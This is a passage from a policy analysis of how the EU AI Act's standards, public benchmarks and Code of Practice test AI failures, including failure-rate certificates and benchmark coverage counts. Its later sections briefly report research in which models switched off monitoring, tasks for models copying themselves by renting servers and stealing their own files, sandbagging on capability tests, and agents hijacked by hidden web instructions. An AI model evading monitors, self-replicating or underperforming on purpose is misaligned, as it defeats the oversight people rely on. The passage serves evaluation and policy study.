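Levy and Perl propose certifying a result instead, using the sampling-based certificate described earlier. A system would pass only if the upper limit on its failure rate were no higher than δ, the probability set by the authority. Anyone could repeat the sampling without seeing inside the model, so a regulator with few AI specialists could check the claim, and the developer could repeat the procedure after each update.

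They illustrate the idea with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The authority divides the total allowance among several conditions:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ.

Each P is the probability of failure in one condition, and each ω is the share of driving in which that condition occurs. Suppose δ is one in a billion. Sensor noise is always present and causes failure with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Glare affects 1% of driving and, when present, causes failure with probability 3 × 10⁻⁸. A scratched lens affects 0.1% and causes failure with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying each P by its ω gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which add up to exactly δ. The probability of failure in glare can be sixty times that from noise without the total exceeding δ, because glare is present a hundredth as often.

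The example has no measured results, and the method would probably be hard to use at this level. Levy and Perl calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. A margin of t with 99% confidence requires about ln(100)/(2t²) samples. A margin of one in a billion therefore requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second.

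The formula requires so many trials because it doesn't account for how rare failures are. A method that counts failure-free trials, as the rule of three does, would require about 4.6 billion trials at the same confidence, which the same computer could finish in under 80 minutes. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's limits are conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. A better formula could solve much of this problem, but testing would still require billions of images that resemble real roads.

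The aviation limit is one failure in a billion per hour of operation, while the sampling measures failures per image, so the two cannot be compared directly. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. One misread image does not necessarily cause a crash, so certification would also require explaining how errors in single images add up to a failure to brake.

Even a precise certificate covers only the conditions the authority listed. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and that the guarantee no longer holds if the road differs materially from the test. For example, if nobody thought of fog, the equation has no term for it. The authority therefore needs a good hazard analysis before it can write the test, and it has the same difficulty judging whether that analysis is complete.

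Levy and Perl leave fairness out of the certificate and say it needs a separate regulatory instrument, so their proposal would partly undo the Act's grouping. The proposal would also give developers a new number to aim for. A company that fails the test can retrain its model on the angles of glare that caused trouble, which Levy and Perl count as an advantage. That would make the car safer in glare, but a company with a limited budget would have less reason to work on hazards the authority hadn't listed.

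## The European standards that turn the requirements into tests

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the failure rate that a certificate must meet. The AI Act instead uses words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, must do much of the work of turning these words into something a provider can test. Once the Commission has cited their standards, following them gives a provider a presumption of conformity.

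### The request and the missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission revised its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they missed too. Slides from the drafting committee, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026. By then CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards the Commission had asked for.

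The committee, JTC 21, dates from 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a group from the committee. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment, and then to a vote of the national bodies. European Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft or vote. About a dozen of them reviewed every draft in February 2025, and the Commission reports that the main problems were how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

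Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The committee's slides mention the difficulty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus and the many experts who were new to writing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard now gives a publication date in January 2027.

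### How the committee divided the requirements

At this level, the Act's single set of requirements partly comes apart. These are the main standards, where "prEN" marks a draft:

| Standard | What it covers | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management: the provider's own procedures | Publication in July 2026, citation in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, for health, safety and fundamental rights | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
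| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | AI trustworthiness framework: logging | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | AI trustworthiness framework: transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | In development |

The "AI trustworthiness framework" was once meant to link the other standards in the set. A contributor to the 2024 draft described it, in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), as an entry point to more detailed standards on accuracy, data, logging and cybersecurity. Luxembourg's standards website, Portail Qualité, later listed it in two parts, the second on accuracy and robustness. The website's 2026 list has three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. In the German catalogue, the entry for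 Part 2 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. Readers of that catalogue would struggle to tell which document will cover robustness, the property in the framework that matters most for dangerous failure.

Different groups also write the standards. Cybersecurity has its own working group, an engineering group handles bias, and a group on operations handles risk and quality management. The standards still depend on one another. For example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that anyone using the dataset standard must also follow parts of the bias standard.

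Each standard also carries its own presumption of conformity. If the maker of the grid controller follows EN 18286, it can presume that its company procedures satisfy Article 17, but not that the controller is safe.

### Why quality management came first

EN 18286 went to public enquiry in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. All the other standards the Commission had requested were still in development that month.

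The obvious explanation is that a management procedure is easier to agree on and to audit. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* presents EN 18286 as a way to turn legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". An auditor can check that a company has a procedure for approving design changes even if nobody has agreed how many good applicants a hiring tool may reject. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defined "quality" as compliance with the AI Act. For more on the scope of fundamental rights, a hard subject, it referred readers to an annex of the risk-management standard, which was itself unfinished.

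The committee's work on risk management also put procedure first. ETUC reports that the committee set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk-management standard sooner.

Quality management finished first, although it appears to have started after the trustworthiness framework, risk management and cybersecurity. In the list that StandICT.eu published in 2024, the trustworthiness framework is the committee's work item 8, risk management is 24, cybersecurity is 29 and quality management is 39. This starting order assumes that the committee numbers its projects as it registers them.

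Existing international models explain somewhat more. Companies have long used ISO 9001 for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because it rests on a different idea of risk, so the committee wrote its own standard. But the draft took many definitions from ISO texts, and its annexes match its clauses to both standards. The committee therefore had a model for the structure. Adopting a whole international text did not guarantee speed. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this "home-grown" standard reached enquiry before an international one on logging that the committee was adopting.

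Disputes over fundamental rights may have slowed the other standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis by the Commission's research centre, which found that no other EU product law of this type builds fundamental rights into its standards in this way. The committee had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider the risk-management draft. ETUC doesn't break the requests down by subject, so some may have concerned only wording.

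Ease of agreement is probably the main reason, but it doesn't predict the order of the remaining drafts. The logging draft is mostly about record-keeping, yet it reached enquiry in the same month as the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which contains real tests. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which is largely about procedure, took just as long.

Fairness did not get priority either. In December 2025 the committee was revising its drafts on risk and cybersecurity but had no working draft of the bias standard. An auditor can compute a selection rate in minutes, but experts from more than twenty countries first have to agree on which gaps between groups count as bias.

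The order is also only weak evidence that grouping is to blame, because procedure came first even though the committee had given each property its own document and, in some cases, its own group of experts. But the documents shared a deadline and a limited pool of experts, so grouping may still have had some effect.

### Test methods, thresholds and documents

The cybersecurity draft goes furthest towards specifying tests. It has clauses on testing whether an attacker can corrupt the training data, fool the model with altered inputs or extract confidential information, and another on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure works. However, the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, compared with about three pages each for testing and documentation. That leaves little room for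 numerical limits suited to different uses.

The drafting team rewrote an earlier version after Commission reviewers sent it back for improvement. The new draft still lets providers use another measure if a technique isn't "reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical file. That is sensible while the tools are immature, but it means the auditor has to judge an argument instead of a test result.

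The quality-management draft devotes about one of its 55 pages to verification and validation, the stage at which a company tests its system. Page counts are a crude measure, and this standard is meant to organise testing rather than specify it. But it is currently the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity under the Act.

Other drafts describe methods, and their stated scopes don't mention a pass mark. The drafts on computer vision and language explain how to choose, apply and interpret accuracy measures, and an international draft does the same for statistical tests of robustness in neural networks. The planned bias standard will cover ways to measure and treat bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", so a company may have a say in what counts as bias in its own product.

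The Commission's criteria for accepting a standard should push the committee towards tests. Under these criteria, requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Reproducibility could be hard to achieve in work on rare failures. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and that it is hard to write red-team procedures precisely enough for independent laboratories to get similar results. They propose counting a test as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation. A test that measures the rate of rejected applicants would easily meet this definition, but a skilled engineer's search for an overlooked hazard might not, because it is useful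 partly for its potential to find something different each time.

### What the standards offer on rare, severe failure

None of the main standards is specifically about rare, severe failures. The risk-management standard comes closest because it supports the Act's duty to identify and reduce hazards. The quality-management draft has a clause on reporting serious incidents, which applies after the harm has occurred. The cybersecurity draft states that it does not guarantee protection against every possible attack.

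Two smaller projects could help. The committee plans a checklist of AI risks and has been working on guidance for applying risk management to critical digital infrastructure. The checklist might remind the maker of the grid controller to simulate ice storms, though a hurried maker could treat it as complete.

Bisconti and Galisai describe what a more demanding standard could contain. The provider would trace every hazard to a safeguard and every safeguard to a test. A team independent of the developers would attack the system. Where nobody knows the right threshold, the provider would release the system in stages and watch for early signs of trouble. It would also maintain an assurance case, the structured argument that safety engineers use, and update it whenever it retrained the model. A committee could require all of this without agreeing on any numerical threshold, but auditors would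 need enough expertise to challenge the argument.

### Who writes the standards

Critics object that private committees with heavy industry membership make these choices. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). The Commission cites a survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

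Both figures could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent, because companies alone account for only 38% of the campaign group's count. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work needs engineers who know the technology and that companies are the main users of standards. It rejects extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to this work because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also points out that an association of small businesses, not a large technology company, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. This answers the complaint about big companies better than the worry about weak tests, because small firms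 may also want cheap procedures.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. The Commission had argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the EU's top court has recognised a public interest in disclosing finished standards but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, she asked the Commission for more openness. The minutes could help explain why quality management came first, since they might show which clauses experts fought over and which they dropped to save time.

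### Should a general standard set thresholds?

The best defence of standards without numerical limits is that the right limit depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that would be acceptable in moderating online content but not in diagnosing disease. They want general standards to define the families of tests and sector standards to set the limits. A clinical standard could set the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect, and a rail standard could use the same type of test with different limits.

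Even similar products can need different tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a kidney cancer model with deliberately altered images. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Each test suited its study, but neither would have revealed the weakness that the other tested for.

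Tamponi and colleagues conclude from this that general standards are not enough. The Commission's request called for concrete, verifiable specifications and, where a standard can't cover every use, at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them. Tamponi and colleagues judged that the robustness standards planned in 2025 didn't meet that request, and warned that vague standards could lead to superficial compliance. Like Bisconti and Galisai, they want a general layer with specific standards beneath it. The two papers disagree mainly about whether the current work is moving toward that design.

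The right limit depends on how a system is used, which is a good reason not to set one limit for every system. A general AI standard could still require a lower probability of failure where the harm would be more severe, as aviation guidelines do. Setting those probabilities would mean deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is uncomfortable for a technical committee. If neither the committee nor a sector's experts decide, the provider will. The maker of the grid controller, for example, would choose its own threshold, and EN 18286 would help it document the choice.

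## What public AI benchmarks test: many questions on bias, almost none on loss of control

Standards for high-risk AI still let providers choose many of their own tests, and developers of language models have had even more freedom. They have often used public benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run on a model and score in the same way. If testing shifts toward whatever is easy to measure, benchmarks are a good place to look for that shift, because a multiple-choice question takes very little effort to run and mark.

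In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six benchmarks concern each of 22 properties listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's separate duties for the most capable models. Thirteen of the properties are capabilities (things a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack), and nine are propensities (things it tends to do, such as discriminate).

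### How the researchers sorted 194,955 questions

Prandi and colleagues first checked which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had reported in public documents. They picked five:

- **MMLU**: 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects
- **BBQ**: 58,492 questions that probe for social stereotypes
- **CommonsenseQA**: 10,962 questions on everyday reasoning
- **Big Bench Hard**: 6,511 difficult reasoning problems
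- **TruthfulQA**: 790 questions that invite common false beliefs

They added a sixth benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer test would fit the Code better. It has 2,500 questions written by experts and was not used in any of the company documents they reviewed.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then labelled every question. It was instructed to attach a property's label if the question directly tested that property, if a correct answer required it, or if it was the question's main concern. To check the labels, five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. At least two of them independently labelled each question in about a fifth of the sample, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini's agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means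 no more than chance would produce.

These are some of the counts:

| Property | Questions | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | MMLU |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | BBQ |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | MMLU |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 | Big Bench Hard and MMLU |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | MMLU |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | MMLU |
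| Power-seeking | 15 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| Autonomy | 5 | MMLU |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | |
| Automated AI research | 0 | |

The benchmarks contain about a thousand times as many questions on bias as on cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy combined. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the dominance of hallucination, bias and unreliability "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks. But a count taken at one moment can't establish that these topics drew effort away from the others.

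### Why the percentages overlap

Prandi and colleagues also report that, in the average benchmark, 61.6% of questions concern hallucination, 31.2% unreliability and 17.2% bias. These shares add up to 110% because a question can have several labels. A hard history question, for example, can count toward both hallucination and unreliability.

The averages also give each benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. Bias makes up 29% of all the questions but only 17.2% when averaged this way, because most of the bias questions are in BBQ, which is just one of the six benchmarks.

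The overlap is worse where the researchers group the properties into the Code's four main risks. They report that 88.2% of the questions cover harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for weapons, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. They got 88.2% by adding up every label for hallucination, bias, handling images and other media, misalignment and manipulation, counting some questions more than once. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested manipulation or deception itself. The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of the 844 questions in that category, 813 carry the label for misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

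### How far to trust the counts

The choice of benchmarks affects the result. In Prandi and colleagues' own survey, only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported BBQ results, and both had also reported tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats. The researchers counted BBQ but not SecureBio's tests. They left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because these had little to do with safety, but that reason doesn't apply to SecureBio's tests. They may not have had access to the questions, since publishing questions about dangerous viruses could help an attacker. If so, any count of public questions will miss some of the most relevant weapons tests.

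Without BBQ, which supplies 96% of the bias questions, the bias count would fall to about 2,000. Adding even a few hundred questions from SecureBio would increase the 17 weapons questions many times over. There would still be more questions on bias, but the gap would be far smaller.

The sample used to check Gemini's labels was also too small to show much about rare subjects. Only about one question in 11,500 is about weapons, so a sample of 597 probably contained none. By the rule of three, the full set could still contain almost 1,000 even if the sample had none. MMLU has more than 100 questions each on computer security and virology, so a looser definition might raise the cyber and weapons counts into the hundreds. But most of those questions would test textbook knowledge, which is poor evidence that a model can carry out an attack.

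Some labels look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although the exam consists largely of mathematics and science problems. It also marked 1,852 as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing unreliability, so it probably gave all three labels to the same questions. Prandi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the exam gives substantial weight to harmful use. The hand-checked sample included only 30 of the exam's questions.

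MMLU supplies about 85% of the questions labelled as testing hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. But a model can give a wrong answer without making anything up, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that these questions test hallucination only incidentally.

The size listed for MMLU is also misleading. Its creators counted about 16,000 questions, but the figure of 115,700 matches the public download, which includes about 100,000 practice questions from other tests. Developers don't normally report scores on those practice questions. Without them, bias would account for more than half of the collection, making it look even more lopsided.

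The number of questions is a poor measure of effort. BBQ's 58,492 questions come from a few hundred written templates filled with different names and groups. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer requires a realistic network, a way to stop the model from escaping, and people to study what it did. One such test could take more work than thousands of BBQ questions.

The three zeros are more believable than the other small numbers because exam questions and questions about stereotypes, however they are labeled, are unlikely to show whether a model would evade its overseers.

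### Why the AI Act did not cause the imbalance

Five of the six benchmarks date from 2022 or earlier, before the Act became law in 2024. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in early 2025, months before the final Code. Their creators built all six for research, so neither the Act nor the way it groups its requirements can have caused the imbalance.

Prandi and colleagues suggest that this imbalance arose because researchers worried about visible failures such as bias and misinformation before they worried about autonomous systems, and because some properties were easier to test. A single multiple-choice answer can reveal a stereotype, but testing whether a model would switch off its monitoring requires a setup with monitoring it can switch off.

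Developers' own reports give little detail on bias, which is evidence against the idea that companies favour bias tests because they are easy. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. They scored how much detail each gave on seven topics, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. Reporting on bias also declined, from an average of 1.5 for the four models released in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025, although it rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

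Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at ten developers or similar organisations. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. They also said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or "if regulation forces us". Law could therefore change what these companies test, for better or worse. The scores measure only what companies published, so some may have tested for bias without publishing the results. Still, the scores make it hard to argue that extensive bias testing at these companies had displaced work on catastrophic risks.

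### Dedicated tests for dangerous capabilities

Researchers were already testing some capabilities that the six benchmarks had no questions about. In December 2024, the research group Apollo published experiments in which some models switched off a monitoring mechanism that interfered with their assigned goal. In April 2025, four months before *Bench-2-CoP*, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covers the steps a model would need to copy itself, such as renting servers and stealing its own files. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but the institute concluded that none of the models it tested yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

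Such tests also affected how companies released their models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of harmful capabilities as a common tool for analysing risk.

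Concern about catastrophe prompted this work, mainly through voluntary policies. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy that called for testing models for particular dangers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits for severe risks and assess their models against those limits. The AI Act's duty to evaluate such risks began to apply only in August 2025.

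The company policies deal with severe dangers separately from bias, an arrangement similar to the one Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favours. But the policies are weak evidence that separation led to the testing, because people who feared a catastrophe enough to write such a policy might have tested for severe dangers anyway.

Prandi and colleagues knew that companies worked with outside testers such as Apollo and METR, but they say these tests are often confidential and aren't part of a standard public system of accountability. That objection is fair, since outsiders can't use a published summary to check the questions or repeat the test. But a lack of openness doesn't show that the testing is missing.

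Reuel and colleagues left out reports from the UK institute, METR and Apollo because the reports covered subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity. Neither study therefore compares the amount of work on bias with the amount on catastrophic risk.

Dedicated tests are also harder to interpret than a bias score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports some support for models potentially having certain properties relevant to loss of control, but mixed evidence for others. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers might also err the other way, by reading human-like intentions into ambiguous behaviour. The assessment cites Summerfield and colleagues, who compare research on scheming AI with 1970s studies of ape language in this respect.

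### What newer studies of benchmarks have found

Nobody seems to have repeated the *Bench-2-CoP* count on a newer set of benchmarks. The closest study is *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 40 benchmarks published since 2023. These benchmarks test whether AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code, behave safely. Six of them, all from 2025 or 2026, deal mainly with autonomy and human control. Public tests have therefore begun to cover the area where Prandi and colleagues found almost nothing.

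Li and colleagues excluded tests like BBQ that involve no actions, so their catalogue can't show whether the balance between tests for bias and tests for catastrophe has changed. Within agent safety, they found that benchmarks mostly cover dangers from outside, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and give less coverage to dangers from the agent's own aims. An outside attack is easier to test because the tester writes the malicious instruction and can see whether the agent follows it. This pattern fits the view that difficulty of measurement influences what gets tested, even among benchmarks unrelated to fairness.

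Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of these benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A developer could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which benchmark it chose to report. Some disagreement is reasonable because the four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still be easy for an attacker to hijack.

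Even a benchmark on the right subject may measure it poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, reports that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity. On such a benchmark, a model that insults the user in one answer out of a hundred gets the same 99% score as a model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent in one answer out of a hundred.

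According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, scores on many widely used safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capabilities. A company can therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice known as "safetywashing". This would be especially misleading for dangerous capabilities, because a more capable model may also be better at planning an attack.

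### COMPL-AI and the attempt to score compliance

A year before the *Bench-2-CoP* count, another group tried to turn the AI Act itself into benchmark scores. The Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in October 2024 (INSAIT, 2024). *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) derives technical requirements from each of six ethical principles in the Act's preamble and matches those requirements with existing benchmarks. It reports results for 12 language models on up to 23 benchmarks.

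They tested robustness, for example, by checking whether a model still answered exam questions correctly when these contained spelling mistakes. They tested resistance to attack with prompts designed to make a model abandon its instructions. They measured bias and fairness with five benchmarks, including BBQ and a test of whether a model's guesses about people's income depended on their sex.

Several requirements had no usable test, including human oversight and corrigibility, which are among those closest to loss of control. Guldimann and colleagues found no technical requirement for a language model in the principle of human oversight because they read it as a rule about how people deploy a system. They couldn't measure corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse what an AI system does, because researchers had no clear definition of it. They also had no adequate way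 to measure whether a model's answers could be explained.

Other tests were too weak to tell models apart. The privacy test looked for personal details that a model might have memorised, but Guldimann and colleagues couldn't see most models' training data and had to guess which details to look for. Every model got a perfect score. The researchers themselves called the privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective.

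These weak tests still affected the overall results. COMPL-AI scored each benchmark from 0 to 1 and took simple averages, on the grounds that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. Mistral-7B, a small French model, scored 0.40 on technical robustness and safety, the lowest of the 12. It scored 0.99 on privacy and data governance, 0.61 on transparency, 0.64 on fairness and 0.98 on societal and environmental well-being. Its overall score was

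(0.40 + 0.99 + 0.61 + 0.64 + 0.98) / 5 ≈ 0.72.

Removing the privacy score would lower the result to 0.66. A developer could also raise the average without improving robustness, for instance by adding a watermark that identifies the model's text, since all 12 models scored zero on watermarking. The Act itself doesn't allow this kind of offsetting. Guldimann and colleagues stress that COMPL-AI isn't an official audit and that they didn't intend it as a ranking. They also published the separate scores, so a careful reader could see Mistral-7B's weakness.

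By March 2026, the *COMPL-AI* page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI listed 27 tests in a rebuilt version of the benchmark, including four on bias and fairness. It had no category for weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or loss of control. The developers planned to add support for the Code's chapter on safety and security. A later project, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), instead tests how well language models can judge whether an AI system complies with the Act.

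### Scoring the worst answer

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe a newer public index built around catastrophic risks in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace, then scored 18 models on the resulting versions.

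Users of the index can switch from a model's average score to one that counts only its worst answer to each item. This lowered scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 72 to 36. The worst answer is a better guide to what an attacker could get from the model, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. But it is the worst of only a few attempts, so it can't support a claim about a one-in-a-million failure.

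Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is uneven. Two language models graded about 12,000 of the answers, including 6,605 on manipulation and 550 on loss of control. These figures exclude answers that the researchers could mark automatically, so they are only a rough guide to the balance of topics.

The researchers also asked 21 people to explore the index and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

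## The AI Act's separate duties for the most capable models, and the agent break-outs of 2026

The EU's Code of Practice names the same four dangers that Emmerson and colleagues' index uses as headings: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Code accompanies the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. That chapter is separate from the Act's requirements for hiring tools and grid controllers. According to the European Parliament, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the chapter, which Parliament and the member states' governments added during negotiations.

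If grouping weakens catastrophic-failure assurance, duties aimed at large-scale harm alone should produce better evidence about it.

### Which models the duties cover

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

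A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so the Act also uses a stand-in. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb,

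C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 120 billion parameters, it would be just over. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after a warning from its scientific panel.

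The law uses a threshold that is easy to audit in place of a property that is hard to measure. This does limited damage because the threshold determines who has to test, not what they test. But it is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to update it or add measures of capability.

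### What the law and the Code ask for

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for these companies. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

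The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must assess the four named dangers and look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they gather evidence, write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model and estimate the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They must complete it before release and run lighter tests at set points during development.

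The company decides what risk is acceptable, but it must commit itself beforehand in a framework that defines tiers of risk, justifies them and describes the safeguards each tier would trigger. For example, a tier might begin where a model gives a novice real help in making a known pathogen, and reaching it might require the company to filter the model's answers and protect the model more tightly against theft. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

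The chapter asks for considerably more than internal control, the self-assessment that most high-risk systems go through:

| Evidence | Internal control | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests against thresholds the provider chose; the assessment adds none | State-of-the-art evaluations, including attacks on the model |
| Outside assessment | None | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
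| Acceptable risk | The provider judges what remains | The provider defines tiers, and the safeguards for each, in advance |
| Sent to the authorities before release | An entry in a register | The full framework and a report on the model |
| Serious incidents | A report to national authorities, usually within 15 days | A report to the AI Office, within 2 days for the gravest |

The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two of the deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

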